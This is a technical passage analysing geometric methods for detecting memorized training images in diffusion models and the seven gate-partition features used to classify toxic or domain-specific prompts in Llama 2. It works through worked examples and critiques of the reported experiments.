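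For a classifier, which doesn't produce images, memorizing a training item means fitting it individually instead of through a general pattern. If one photograph of a cat is labeled "lorry", nothing in the other photographs supports that label, so a network that outputs "lorry" for this photograph has probably memorized it.

Overfitting usually means that a model performs better on average on its training data than on new data. A model can memorize individual training samples without noticeably overfitting. For example, a generator that copies 100 of its million training images has memorized only 0.01% of them, which would hardly affect its average training error.

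Some images vary little for legitimate reasons. If a prompt asks for a black background, a good model should produce almost the same background pixels every time. These pixels will match those of many training images, but the model hasn't copied any particular one. A memorization detector based on geometry has to distinguish this simplicity from copying.

### The memorized-prompt experiment

Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested whether partition statistics differ between memorized and ordinary images. They used 100 prompts that lead Stable Diffusion to reproduce training images, and 100 captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. For each prompt, they ran 50 denoising steps from the same random seeds and computed the decoder's local scaling, local rank and local complexity along the way.

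All of these runs used classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt c and once without it. The sampler then uses

ε = ε(x_t) + w·[ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t)],

where x_t is the current noisy latent and w is the guidance scale, here 7.5. A larger w exaggerates the effect of the prompt.

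The average statistics differed significantly between the two groups. In the 2024 version of the study, Humayun and colleagues report that memorized prompts had much lower local scaling, higher local rank and a smoother decoder map, which means lower local complexity. They plot the statistics over the denoising steps but don't state the size of the differences at any step.

The reported effect of guidance on local complexity is inconsistent. Humayun and colleagues write in 2025 that stronger guidance raised complexity, but a few sentences later they write that it lowered complexity. The 2024 version describes only a decrease. Both versions describe a smoother map for memorized prompts, but the contradiction about guidance makes complexity the least reliable of the three results.

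Stronger guidance also lowered local scaling, especially in the last denoising steps, so a monitor that flags low scaling could wrongly flag strongly guided samples as memorized. Local rank might help separate the two because stronger guidance lowered it while memorization raised it, but the random projection described earlier lets rank vary only slightly.

### What else could explain the lower scaling

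Humayun and colleagues observed that memorized images tend to take shape earlier in denoising, so their latents may contain less noise at a given step than those of ordinary images. Since noise raises local scaling, the lower noise alone could produce part of the difference in local scaling between the two groups of prompts during the intermediate steps.

Visual detail could account for another part of the difference. COCO captions often describe busy scenes, and busy photographs tend to have higher local scaling. If the memorized prompts led to plainer pictures, their scaling would be lower even without copying. When the researchers steered Stable Diffusion towards lower local scaling, the images became blurred and lost detail, particularly in the background. Low local scaling can thus result from a simple change in appearance.

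A more basic problem is that these statistics describe the decoder, but memorization happens in the diffusion model, which turns a prompt and random noise into a latent. The decoder receives only the latent, not the prompt. If a new photograph encoded to the same latent that a memorized prompt produces, the decoder's scaling, rank and complexity would be identical for both, although the diffusion model has memorized nothing about the photograph. Decoder statistics can reveal memorization only indirectly, if memorized images share some visible property.

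A significant difference between averages doesn't show how accurate a detector would be, as with the t-tests on unfamiliar images. If values are normally distributed with equal spread, the 95% confidence intervals for the averages of two groups of 100 prompts stop overlapping once the ROC-AUC reaches only 61%. The actual separation may be much better, but Humayun and colleagues report no ROC-AUC or error rate for memorization.

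Computing local scaling and local rank takes almost four seconds per latent on the hardware used, so all 50 steps of one image would take over three minutes. Computing local complexity for the same steps would take about six seconds.

### Local complexity around odd labels

For classifiers, the evidence on memorization comes from averages over many training samples. As described earlier, training on random labels prolonged the rise in local complexity, which suggests that networks need a finer partition to fit labels that follow no pattern. These averages don't show that local complexity is high around a single sample with an odd label.

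Memorizing a sample with an unusual label can require extra boundaries in a network's partition. Suppose the training inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the network should output a negative number for all of them except 3, which needs a positive output because of its unusual label. If 3 also needed a negative output, a constant function would fit the data and the partition would need no boundaries. The positive output requires at least one boundary between 2 and 4, because an affine function that is negative at 2 and 4 is also negative at 3.

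The boundary need not be close to 3. The function 0.5 − |x − 3| bends only at x = 3, but the network could also learn a function that rises between 2.2 and 2.6, stays flat until 3.4 and falls until 3.8. Within a radius of 0.3, there would then be no boundaries around the odd label and one around each of its correctly labelled neighbours, 2 and 4. A monitor that flags high complexity would flag the two neighbours and miss the memorized item.

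The experiments on training dynamics are a similar reason for caution, because no fixed rule about complexity separated training points from test points in every network and at every stage of training. Local complexity may help show that a network is fitting random labels, but there is little reason to expect it to identify individual memorized samples.

### The manifold memorization hypothesis

Ross and colleagues describe memorization in generators through local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which samples can vary near a point. They compare two values at a training sample x: LID_θ(x) for the samples the model produces, and LID_*(x) for the true distribution behind the training data. According to their manifold memorization hypothesis, a model memorizes x if it can produce x but its outputs vary in too few directions there. This can happen in two ways:

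- In overfitting-driven memorization, LID_θ(x) < LID_*(x). The true data vary in more directions than the model's outputs.
- In data-driven memorization, LID_θ(x) ≈ LID_*(x), but both are small. The model reproduces the true distribution correctly, and that distribution has little variety near x.

Suppose the training points lie on a two-dimensional surface. A model that puts separate spikes of probability on three of the points can only reproduce them exactly, and its local intrinsic dimension there is 0. A model that produces a curve through the three points has a dimension of 1 there. It still memorizes them, but with one degree of freedom. A model that covers the surface has a dimension of 2 and generalizes. If a model fits the data badly, comparing its dimension with the surface's can't show whether it has memorized the points.

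The case with one degree of freedom resembles a template copy. Ross and colleagues show a training image that Stable Diffusion 1.5 is known to memorize and seven generated images from the same low-dimensional set. A measure of exact similarity might miss such variants, but a low dimension would still indicate that something restricts them.

The framework also helps explain known causes of memorization, such as duplicated images and very specific captions. If the training data contains many copies of one poster, the data distribution has a spike at that poster, and a model that reproduces the spike has fitted the distribution correctly. If a caption belongs to only one training image, the model can learn what the caption means only from that image.

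Ross and colleagues count duplicates as data-driven memorization, but Kim and Lee reserve that category for naturally simple images, because duplicates result from how developers collected the data. Kim and Lee's approach seems more useful for a monitor, because a copied poster can infringe copyright however often it appeared in the training set, while a plain black background is harmless.

The main practical difficulty is that LID_*(x) is unknown for real images. A monitor can estimate LID_θ(x) from the model, but a low value could mean that the model has overfitted or that the image is simple. Ross and colleagues discuss image complexity as a confounder when local intrinsic dimension is used as a detector. They tested the hypothesis on synthetic data and image datasets, using diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (an older kind of image generator).

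Low dimension together with high density can also mean that an image is unfamiliar, as in the likelihood paradox. The model often generates memorized images but practically never generates unfamiliar ones, so a monitor must take into account whether the image came from the model or from outside.

In the memorized-prompt experiment, memorized images had higher local rank. This neither supports nor refutes the hypothesis, because local rank and local intrinsic dimension describe different things. If a prompt always leads to the same latent, the outputs for that prompt have a local intrinsic dimension of 0. The decoder's matrix at that latent can still preserve thousands of directions, because it describes how the image would change if the latent changed.

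### How strongly the prompt affects the noise prediction

The most widely used detector doesn't estimate a dimension. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measure the difference between the two noise predictions that guidance already requires:

D = ‖ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t)‖.

An ordinary prompt such as "a dog on a beach" fits many possible images, so it shifts the prediction only moderately. A memorized prompt determines most of the image and shifts the prediction much more, so a high D suggests memorization. The detector needs almost no extra computation and can flag a prompt at the first denoising step, before the image is generated. Wen and colleagues report high accuracy even at that step, with a single generation per prompt.

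This detector also has a geometric interpretation. The score of a noisy image is the gradient of its log-density, ∇log p(x_t), and equals minus the predicted noise divided by the noise level σ. D is therefore proportional to the difference between the scores with and without the prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (Jeon et al., 2024) connects this difference to sharpness, meaning how steeply the log-density falls away around a point.

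The sharpness of a peak in the log-density can be measured by its curvature, which is minus the second derivative along a given direction and is higher for narrower peaks. Suppose a noisy image is x_t = αx_0 + σn, where x_0 is the final image and n is standard normal noise. If the prompt always produces the same final image, x_t has variance σ² in every direction, and the curvature is 1/σ². If x_0 is normally distributed with variance s² along some direction, the curvature along that direction is lower, at 1/(α²s² + σ²). Copying a single training image therefore produces the highest curvature possible at a given noise level.

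Two facts connect curvature to the score difference:

1. The average squared length of a score equals the average total curvature, which is the sum of the curvatures over all directions.
2. The score without a prompt is the average of the scores with a prompt, taken over all prompts that could have produced x_t.

It follows that, for perfectly trained predictions,

average of ‖∇log p(x_t | c) − ∇log p(x_t)‖² = average total curvature with the prompt − average total curvature without it.

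The averages cover all prompts and their noisy images, so the equation needn't hold for a single prompt. The equation still shows why a detector that never computes a second derivative can respond to sharpness. Jeon and colleagues interpret Wen and colleagues' detector as measuring this sharpness gap. Kim and Lee likewise derive that the score difference approximates a difference in curvature.

Jeon and colleagues also use sharpness to prevent copying. Their method, SAIL, selects initial noise from regions where the probability landscape is less sharp, then generates the image as usual. It requires no retraining and avoids changing the prompt, since doing so can harm image quality. SAIL relies on sharpness being informative before the first denoising step. It also implies that the starting noise influences whether the model copies, so the same prompt may produce a copy in one run and a new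 image in another. A label for a whole prompt, as in the experiment with 100 memorized prompts, can then be wrong for some of its images.

### Locating the copied part of an image

Local intrinsic dimension and total sharpness each give one number for a whole image, which Kim and Lee argue isn't enough to detect template copies. Suppose two images of 64 × 64 pixels each have a local intrinsic dimension of 64. In the first, the 64 degrees of freedom change the shape, pose and lighting of the whole scene. In the second, all 64 are inside one patch of 8 × 8 pixels, and the other 4,032 pixels always match a training image. Only the second is a template copy, so local intrinsic dimension can't distinguish the two cases.

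They demonstrate the problem with four-pixel images, and the version here uses round numbers. Let z1 and z2 be independent standard normal variables. In the "spread" model, the first two pixels equal z1 and the other two equal z2. In the "template" model, the first two pixels equal √2·z1 and √2·z2, and the other two equal 0. Both models then add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel. The table gives the curvature of the log-density for each pixel.

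| Model | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 50.2 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 201 |
| Template | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 201 |

The curvature of each pixel distinguishes the two models, because it is high exactly where the template model's pixels are fixed. Both models have two degrees of freedom and the same total curvature, so these measures cannot separate them.

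To apply this to a diffusion model, Kim and Lee relate the curvature at a noisy image to the uncertainty that remains about the final one. If c_i is the curvature for pixel i, the variance of that pixel in the final image, given x_t, is

Var(x_0,i | x_t) = (σ² − σ⁴c_i) / α².

If c_i reaches its maximum of 1/σ², the variance is 0 and the pixel's value is fixed. The same formula applies to each entry of a latent in Stable Diffusion. A map of the c_i values shows where the prompt and the current noisy image have already determined the final image.

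Looking at parts of the image separately also helps sensitivity. A copied logo of 8 × 8 pixels makes up 1.6% of a 64 × 64 image, so even a very strong signal there could disappear in a total over the whole image. Comparing whole images has the same weakness, since differences outside the copied part reduce the measured similarity.

### Plain images that are not copies

High curvature alone doesn't prove memorization. Kim and Lee give the example of a non-memorized image generated from a prompt that asks for a black background. The background pixels have high curvature because they hardly vary. Simple areas outside the copied part of a partly memorized image can have high curvature for the same reason.

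The proposed solution is to subtract the curvature of a baseline model that fits the data less closely. The baseline can be the same diffusion model without the prompt, or an earlier training checkpoint with the prompt. Without the prompt, the model has to represent every kind of image, so it tends to fit any particular kind more loosely. If an area is naturally simple, the baseline should also have high curvature there, and the difference should be small. The difference should be large where the full model has memorized details that the baseline hasn't.

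A calculation shows how well this can work at different noise levels. The example uses 100-pixel images and α = 1. One prompt specifies a plain image of a certain shade, and another leads to an exact copy of a detailed image. Both prompts determine every pixel, so the curvature before subtraction is 1/σ² for every pixel in both images. Under the baseline, the plain image's pixels all share one unknown shade, while the detailed image's pixels vary independently. The shade and each independent pixel have a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the share of the curvature that remains after subtraction.

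| Noise level σ | Plain image | Copied detailed image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 99% |

The two images are indistinguishable at every noise level before subtraction but differ clearly at moderate and low noise afterward. The baseline can estimate the shade of a plain image by averaging 100 noisy pixels, but it cannot infer the details of the copied image this way. At very high noise, even the shade is uncertain, and the two values differ by only a factor of two.

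This suggests a trade-off between detecting memorization early and recognizing plain images. Kim and Lee computed their black-background example at the last sampling step, when almost no noise remains. The detector by Wen and colleagues also subtracts a baseline, so it should have some protection against plain images. But at the first denoising step, the model without the prompt has little information about the final image, so a prompt that legitimately determines most of an image might produce a high score. Good results against ordinary prompts don't rule this out, because most of them don't ask for plain images.

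An earlier checkpoint may be a better baseline for early detection because it also receives the prompt, so it can predict a black background from the start without inferring it from the noisy image. But the developers must have kept the checkpoint, and the monitor has to run a second model.

Both baselines can fail if they have also memorized the image. For example, if a poster appears so often in the training data that the model can reproduce it without a prompt, the curvature is high with and without the prompt, and subtraction removes the evidence of memorization. Subtraction also removes the signal from plain areas of a copied image, although missing these areas usually matters less than missing the distinctive parts.

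Kim and Lee tested their curvature method on Stable Diffusion, using masks of the areas where generated images match training images. It located these areas better than Bright Ending, an earlier method that uses the model's attention to the prompt at the final denoising step. Bright Ending also tended to mark areas that the model hadn't copied, and it depends on a particular type of attention layer. The curvature method requires only the model's noise predictions and their derivatives.

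### Cost, timing and confirmation

The table compares the signals by how much extra computation they need and when a monitor can use them. None of the first five needs the training images while the monitor is running.

| Signal | Extra computation | When a monitor can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference | Almost none if the model uses guidance | From the first denoising step |
| Sharpness | Derivatives of the noise predictions | From the initial noise |
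| Curvature difference | Curvature for the model and a baseline | Most reliable near the final step |
| Local intrinsic dimension | Up to thousands of model evaluations, depending on the estimator | On a finished image |
| Decoder scaling and rank | Almost four seconds per latent | At any step |
| Search of the training set | Comparison with all stored training images | On a finished image |

The score difference is the best first choice for a monitor because it takes little compute, works early and measures the model that memorizes. The decoder statistics are slower and less direct, and their accuracy is unknown. Curvature differences are more useful for examining an image that another detector has flagged.

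Only a search of the training set can confirm that a generated image is a copy. The geometric signals measure how little the model's output can vary, but they don't identify the image it produces. If a model always responds to a prompt with the same image, the density has a sharp peak with the same curvature and dimension whether that image is from the training set or new.

Earlier work detected memorized samples by comparing a generated image with every training image, using either the distance between pixel values or features from a separate network that recognizes copies. Kim and Lee describe this as too computationally demanding for large models and datasets. Stable Diffusion's training data contain billions of images.

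A signal that takes little compute can reduce the number of training-set searches. Suppose 100 of a million generated images are copies, and a detector using the signal catches 95 of them at a false positive rate of 1%. It flags about 10,100 images, of which fewer than 1% are copies. Searching the training set for the flagged images takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to search for all million, and it removes most of the false alarms. For template copies, a curvature map could improve the search further by restricting the comparison to the part of the image that the model seems to have copied.

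## Seven partition features of a language-model prompt

In a language model, a partition statistic has a separate value for every token in every layer, so long prompts produce more values than short ones. Balestriero and colleagues reduce these values to seven numbers per layer, whatever the length of the prompt. A classifier can then use the numbers to detect toxic prompts.

### From token vectors to features

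Each layer of a Llama 2 model contains a feedforward block with three weight matrices, called the gate, up and down projections. In Llama-2-7B, as Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, reports, a token's vector has 4,096 entries and each block has 11,008 units. The features use only the gate projection:

1. Multiply the token's vector x by the gate projection. This gives one signed number per unit, h_k = w_k·x.
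2. Compute the token's active fraction, the share of units with h_k > 0.
3. Compute the token's boundary distance, the smallest value of |h_k| / ‖w_k‖ over the units.
4. Summarize both statistics over all tokens. Features 1 to 4 are the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the active fraction. Features 5 to 7 are the minimum, mean and standard deviation of the boundary distance.

At seven features per layer, Llama-2-7B has 224 features across 32 layers, and Llama-2-70B has 560 across 80. Computing the features requires no labels, but training a toxicity classifier on them does.

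The formulas use the mean sign, while the published code uses the active fraction. This halves the standard deviation and shifts the other three features, but a linear classifier can compensate by changing its weights. The code also uses PyTorch's default standard deviation, which divides by the number of tokens minus one.

### A prompt of three tokens

Suppose the vectors have two entries and the layer has three gate units with weights (0.6, 0.8), (8, −6) and (3, −4). These weight vectors have lengths 1, 10 and 5.

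| Token | Vector | Gate values | Active fraction | Distances to the three boundaries | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1.4, 2, −1 | 2/3 | 1.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | (1.4, 0.2) | 1, 10, 3.4 | 1 | 1, 1, 0.68 | 0.68 |
| C | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1, −10, −6.2 | 1/3 | 1, 1, 1.24 | 1 |

For token B, the first unit has the smallest gate value, but the third unit's boundary is nearest because its weight vector is five times as long as the first unit's.

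The seven features are:

| Feature | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mean active fraction | (2/3 + 1 + 1/3) / 3 | 0.667 |
| 2. Minimum active fraction | Token C | 0.333 |
| 3. Maximum active fraction | Token B | 1 |
| 4. Standard deviation of the active fraction | √((0² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) / 2) | 0.333 |
| 5. Minimum boundary distance | Token A | 0.2 |
| 6. Mean boundary distance | (0.2 + 0.68 + 1) / 3 | 0.627 |
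| 7. Standard deviation of the boundary distance | √((0.427² + 0.053² + 0.373²) / 2) | 0.403 |

### Is the affine description exact?

Balestriero and colleagues call the piecewise affine description an "exact formulation" of the feedforward blocks in current language models. They argue that the smooth activation function SiLU is a ReLU with probabilistic region membership, as in the soft partitions described earlier. This accounts for the smooth gate but leaves out the up projection. The full block computes

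FFN(x) = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)],

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested this design, called SwiGLU, along with several relatives. According to *Prox* (2026), it is still the most widely used gated design in modern language models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3.

Despite the similar name, the sigmoid-gated linear unit in Balestriero and Baraniuk's theory is SiLU, which lacks SwiGLU's second projection. Their theorem for hard partitions covers a linear operation followed by a convex piecewise affine function, and a product of two projections doesn't have this form.

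The description fails even for ReGLU, a variant that replaces SiLU with a hard ReLU. A unit that is on contributes (w_k·x)(u_k·x), where u_k is its weight vector in the up projection. The product of two linear functions is quadratic, so the map on each region is generally quadratic. *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (Queiruga, 2026) expands the units this way and describes gated layers as piecewise quadratic.

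A lemma in *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) provides a simple counterexample. Take a single input x and two gated units, one with both of its weights equal to 1 and the other with both equal to −1. With ReLU gates, their sum is

max(0, x)·x + max(0, −x)·(−x) = x².

For all positive x, the first unit is on and the second is off. But the slope of x² is 2 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 3, so no single affine map describes this region. The slope also doesn't jump at the boundary x = 0. The sum is still exactly x² with SiLU gates.

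A gated layer can still be written as a linear map at one particular input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) does this by freezing the gate at its value for that input. In the example, freezing the gates at x = 3 gives the map 3x, which correctly returns 9. At x = 4, the same map returns 12 instead of 16, although both points lie in the same region.

The gate projection still divides the space of token vectors by flat hyperplanes, so the sign partition remains and the seven features are well-defined statistics of it. With a hard gate, crossing a boundary also switches a unit's contribution on or off, whereas the actual SwiGLU gate changes it gradually because the function is continuously differentiable, as *Hista and Numca* (2026) notes. The map on each region is no longer affine, so local scaling and local rank would vary within a region, and the activation pattern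 alone would not determine them.

### What the gate signs leave out

The second projection also changes what it means for a unit to be "on". Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a unit with a strongly positive gate can have a strongly positive or strongly negative output, depending on the up projection. Suppose the first unit in the three-token example has up weights (1, −1) and a hard gate. The active fraction counts the unit as on for all three tokens because its gate is positive each time, but its outputs are 0 for A, 1.2 for B and −1.6 for C.

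A unit with a negative gate isn't fully off either. SiLU turns a gate value of −1 into about −0.27, so an up value of 3 gives an output of −0.81. Gerstner and Schütze found units in which these weakly negative gates clearly matter, and caution against treating SiLU as essentially a ReLU.

The active fraction also counts every active unit equally, however large its output. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) reports that a few units in LLaMA have much larger outputs than the rest, and that removing small outputs barely affected performance until about 70% were gone. Many of the units it counts as active may therefore contribute little to the model's behavior.

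Shazeer's experiments suggest that the second projection matters more than the shape of the gate. Shazeer trained versions of a text-to-text transformer to fill in missing segments of text, and all versions had the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation. The table gives each version's log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better).

| Activation function | Without a second projection | With a second projection |
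|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| SiLU | 1.683 | 1.636 |
| None | – | 1.648 |

Replacing ReLU with SiLU changed the result by less than 0.01 in both columns, whereas adding the second projection improved it by 0.03 to 0.05. The version in the last row multiplies two linear projections without an activation function, so its feedforward layers have no sign partition, yet it performed almost as well as ReGLU. Shazeer does not explain the improvement.

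Queiruga suggests that gated layers may work well because their pieces are quadratic. In experiments on fitting a one-dimensional curve, the error fell roughly as the inverse square of the number of units in a ReLU layer and as the inverse cube in a gated layer. Queiruga acknowledges that this effect may not dominate in large models trained on real data. But if it matters there, the piecewise affine description omits what makes the gated layer work well.

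### Cone-shaped regions

Llama's gate projection has no biases, so every boundary w_k·x = 0 passes through the origin. Multiplying x by a positive number multiplies every gate value by the same number, which changes no signs. Each region is therefore a cone that extends infinitely from the origin.

In the three-token example, the three boundaries are lines through the origin that divide the plane into six wedges. Multiplying token A's vector by ten gives (10, 10), with gate values 14, 20 and −10. The active fraction is still 2/3, but the boundary distance rises from 0.2 to 2. In general, the distance is the length of the vector times the sine of its angle to the nearest boundary.

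Llama normalizes each token vector with RMSNorm before the feedforward block. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. In Llama-2-7B, every token vector has length √4096 = 64 after the division and before the gains. Most changes in length therefore don't affect the features, so they can't be used to detect an unfamiliar prompt by the size of its vectors.

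Balestriero and colleagues argue that neither normalization nor the skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output, changes which region an input lies in. This holds for normalization if it only rescales the vector. Some transformers use a version that also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, which can change their signs. For example, (3, 1) becomes (1, −1), so a unit with weights (0, 1) switches from on to off. The published code avoids this problem because it uses the vector that enters the gate projection.

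Boundary distance also depends on whether the gains are multiplied into the weight matrices that follow, as Cancedda does, even though this leaves the model's outputs unchanged. If all gains are 0.5, multiplying them in halves the gate weights without changing the gate values. The active fractions stay the same, but every boundary distance doubles. A classifier trained on the distance features of one copy of a model may therefore not work on another copy that behaves identically.

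### How small the distances are

With 11,008 boundaries, a token is almost always very close to at least one. We can estimate how close by assuming that the signed distances from a token to the boundaries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The standard deviation of 1 matches that of a length-64 vector's component along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the entries of the vectors entering Llama-3-8B's feedforward blocks look approximately Gaussian, which is rough support for assuming a normal distribution.

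For a small t, the probability that a given boundary lies within distance t is about 0.8t. The expected number of boundaries within t is about 0.8 × 11,008 × t, which reaches one at t ≈ 0.00011, also the average distance to the nearest boundary. The median distance to a single unit's boundary is 0.67, about 6,000 times as large. The estimate doesn't depend much on the centre of the distribution. If most gates were negative, with an average signed distance of −1, the nearest boundary would be about 0.00019 away.

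Rounding errors can be larger than this. Models often run with 16-bit numbers, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) gives the precision of the two common formats as 10 bits after the leading digit for float16 and 7 for bfloat16. Under the same Gaussian assumption, rounding a token's vector to bfloat16 changes its signed distance to a boundary by about 0.0017, or 15 times the average smallest distance. With float16, the change is about 0.0002, still almost twice the average smallest distance. Rounding may therefore change which unit has the nearest boundary.

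The error can also vary between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* describes how the number of prompts in a batch can change this order. The same prompt can then have different computed boundary distances depending on which other prompts the server is processing.

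Active fractions are much less sensitive. In the Gaussian example, rounding to bfloat16 changes the sign of about six of the 11,008 units. That shifts the active fraction by at most 0.05 percentage points, and usually by less because some changes cancel out.

Even with exact arithmetic, a single token's boundary distance depends mostly on chance. The smallest of many independent distances approximately follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Averaging over 100 tokens reduces this variation to about 10% of the mean, so feature 6 can still detect whether a prompt brings unusually many gate values close to zero. But feature 7 would then nearly equal feature 6 for long prompts and add little information.

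### Prompt length and the start token

Feature 5 takes the minimum over tokens as well as units, so it tends to shrink as a prompt gets longer. Under the same assumptions, it averages about 0.00001 for ten tokens and 0.0000001 for 1,000. A classifier could use it as a crude measure of prompt length. When Balestriero and colleagues used each feature alone to identify a prompt's dataset, feature 5 was slightly less informative than the others.

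The minimum and maximum active fractions also depend on length, though less strongly. If the fractions are independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for ten tokens and 3.2 for 1,000.

The start token, which comes before the text of a prompt, limits these extremes further. Cancedda notes that this token's vectors are the same for every prompt, because a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. Its active fraction in each layer is therefore fixed, and the minimum can't rise above that value or the maximum fall below it. If the start token has the lowest active fraction in some layer for all prompts, feature 2 is constant there and carries no information.

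Padding could also cause a problem, because the published code includes every position in its summaries. Software often adds filler tokens to give all prompts in a batch the same length, and anyone using the code on such batches would need to exclude those tokens first.

### What the summaries discard

For a 100-token prompt, Llama-2-7B computes about 35 million gate values, which the method reduces to 224 features. Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge that this is a "very aggressive dimensionality reduction" and consider the features best suited to coarse tasks such as detecting toxicity or identifying a text's domain.

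The most important information the features discard is which units are on. Balestriero and colleagues present features 1 to 4 as capturing which region each token falls in, but the six wedges in the example have only four different active fractions, so the active fraction alone cannot always identify the region. If one unit responded mainly to insults and another mainly to cooking terms, swapping their states would leave all four features unchanged.

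The features also ignore the order of the token vectors. The three-token example gives the same seven numbers for A, B, C as for C, A, B. In a real model, word order still affects the features indirectly, because attention mixes information between tokens before each feedforward block. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" therefore produce different vectors and probably slightly different features. But the features don't show which token produced an extreme value, or whether the token with the lowest active fraction is also closest to a boundary.

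A prompt's meaning can affect the features only by changing how many gates are positive or how close they are to zero, so two sentences with opposite meanings can have the same features. Changing a block's up and down projections would change its output but not its features for the same token vectors. The features' definitions don't link high or low values to toxicity, so a classifier has to learn any such relation from labelled prompts.

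Averaging can also hide a short toxic passage in a long prompt. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tokens are toxic and have an active fraction 0.05 higher than the others in some layer. They raise the mean by 0.001. If the active fractions of ordinary tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean has a standard deviation of about 0.0016 across harmless prompts of this length, which is more than the toxic passage adds. A detector would have to combine small shifts from several features or layers to find the passage.

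## What the toxicity experiments show

Balestriero and colleagues trained standard classifiers on the seven features from each layer, without changing the language models, and report ROC-AUCs above 99% for detecting toxic text. How much these scores show about toxicity depends on which texts counted as toxic and which as harmless.

### The Omni-Toxic comparison

The main dataset, Omni-Toxic, takes some of its toxic texts from Jigsaw, a 2017 competition dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled by human raters. The others are 20,000 documents from the Pile, a large collection of text from 22 sources. The researchers inserted one toxic sentence into each document at a random position. The harmless texts are the same 20,000 documents without the insertion, plus about 15,000 general knowledge questions from the Dolly dataset.

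A linear classifier using all 224 features of Llama-2-7B reached a ROC-AUC of 99.18%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 94.68% using only the 21 features from the first three layers. Six publicly available toxicity classifiers scored between about 65% and 82%. Balestriero and colleagues give the three-layer result as 95.68% in one place, but 94.68% is consistent with the 12.6-point lead they report over the best of these six classifiers.

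The three-layer detector takes about a twelfth of the time but ranks over six times as many pairs of toxic and harmless texts in the wrong order. The results don't include a true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, so they don't show how many toxic texts either detector would catch at an acceptable false alarm rate.

To monitor a model other than Llama-2-7B, developers would have to run Llama alongside it or train a new classifier on the other model's features. Running Llama alongside it would take little compute with the early-layer detector, which needs only three of Llama's 32 layers.

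The test setup gives the spline detectors an advantage over the six rival models. Balestriero and colleagues trained their own classifiers on Omni-Toxic texts but did not retrain the rivals. At least three rivals were trained on Jigsaw comments, and one on the collection that supplied the inserted sentences, but none on long documents with a single toxic sentence. The rivals are also BERT-type models, which usually read at most 512 tokens, while the spline detectors read up to 1,024. Unless the software splits a document into parts, such a model misses any toxic sentence beyond its limit.

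Training on the right data can make a large difference. Further training on data from *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), the source of the inserted sentences, improved existing classifiers by 7% to 19% on three sets of human-written text. A fair comparison would train the six rivals on the same Omni-Toxic texts and include a simple classifier based on word counts, to show how much of the task requires a language model.

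### Identifying where a text comes from

In another experiment, Balestriero and colleagues used the same features to identify which of seven sources a text came from. Five were parts of the Pile: computer code, mathematical exercises, legal documents, biomedical abstracts and patents. The other two were the Dolly questions and the Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw's raters had labelled clean. Clean comments made up 90% of the roughly 223,000 texts. The researchers trained the classifiers on 70% of the texts and tested them on the rest.

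With Llama-2-7B and a linear classifier, the ROC-AUC ranged from 99.33% for clean Wikipedia comments to 100% for mathematical exercises. The test set contained only 63 mathematical exercises, so the perfect score is less certain than the others.

The classifier also needed few labels. With 1% of the training labels, it had one labelled mathematical exercise, 15 code files and 105 Dolly questions. Its ROC-AUC was still 99.31% for the exercises, 98.60% for code, 98.18% for Dolly and 96.11% for clean Wikipedia comments.

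Any single feature from any layer was enough to recognize the mathematical exercises, and features from the first few layers identified the other sources almost perfectly. Code, patents and casual comments differ in vocabulary and punctuation, which affect the token vectors from the first layer on.

### Source as a substitute for toxicity

In Omni-Toxic as described above, every Wikipedia comment is toxic and every Dolly question is harmless. A classifier can therefore label many texts correctly just by recognizing their source.

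Suppose half the toxic texts are Wikipedia comments and half are Pile documents with an insertion. The harmless texts are 20,000 unaltered Pile documents and 15,000 Dolly questions. A detector that can distinguish the sources but not detect the insertions could score all Wikipedia comments high, all Pile documents medium and all Dolly questions low. Every toxic comment would then outrank every harmless text, and every Pile document with an insertion would outrank the Dolly questions and tie with the unaltered Pile documents. If ties count as half, the ROC-AUC is 86%, which is higher than the best public classifier's, even though the detector doesn't detect any toxicity.

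The spline detectors scored higher than this, so they must also have responded to the insertions. With the same proportions, a detector with an overall ROC-AUC of 99.18% must score at least 97% when separating Pile documents with insertions from those without. The three-layer detector, with an overall score of 94.68%, must reach at least 81% on the same comparison.

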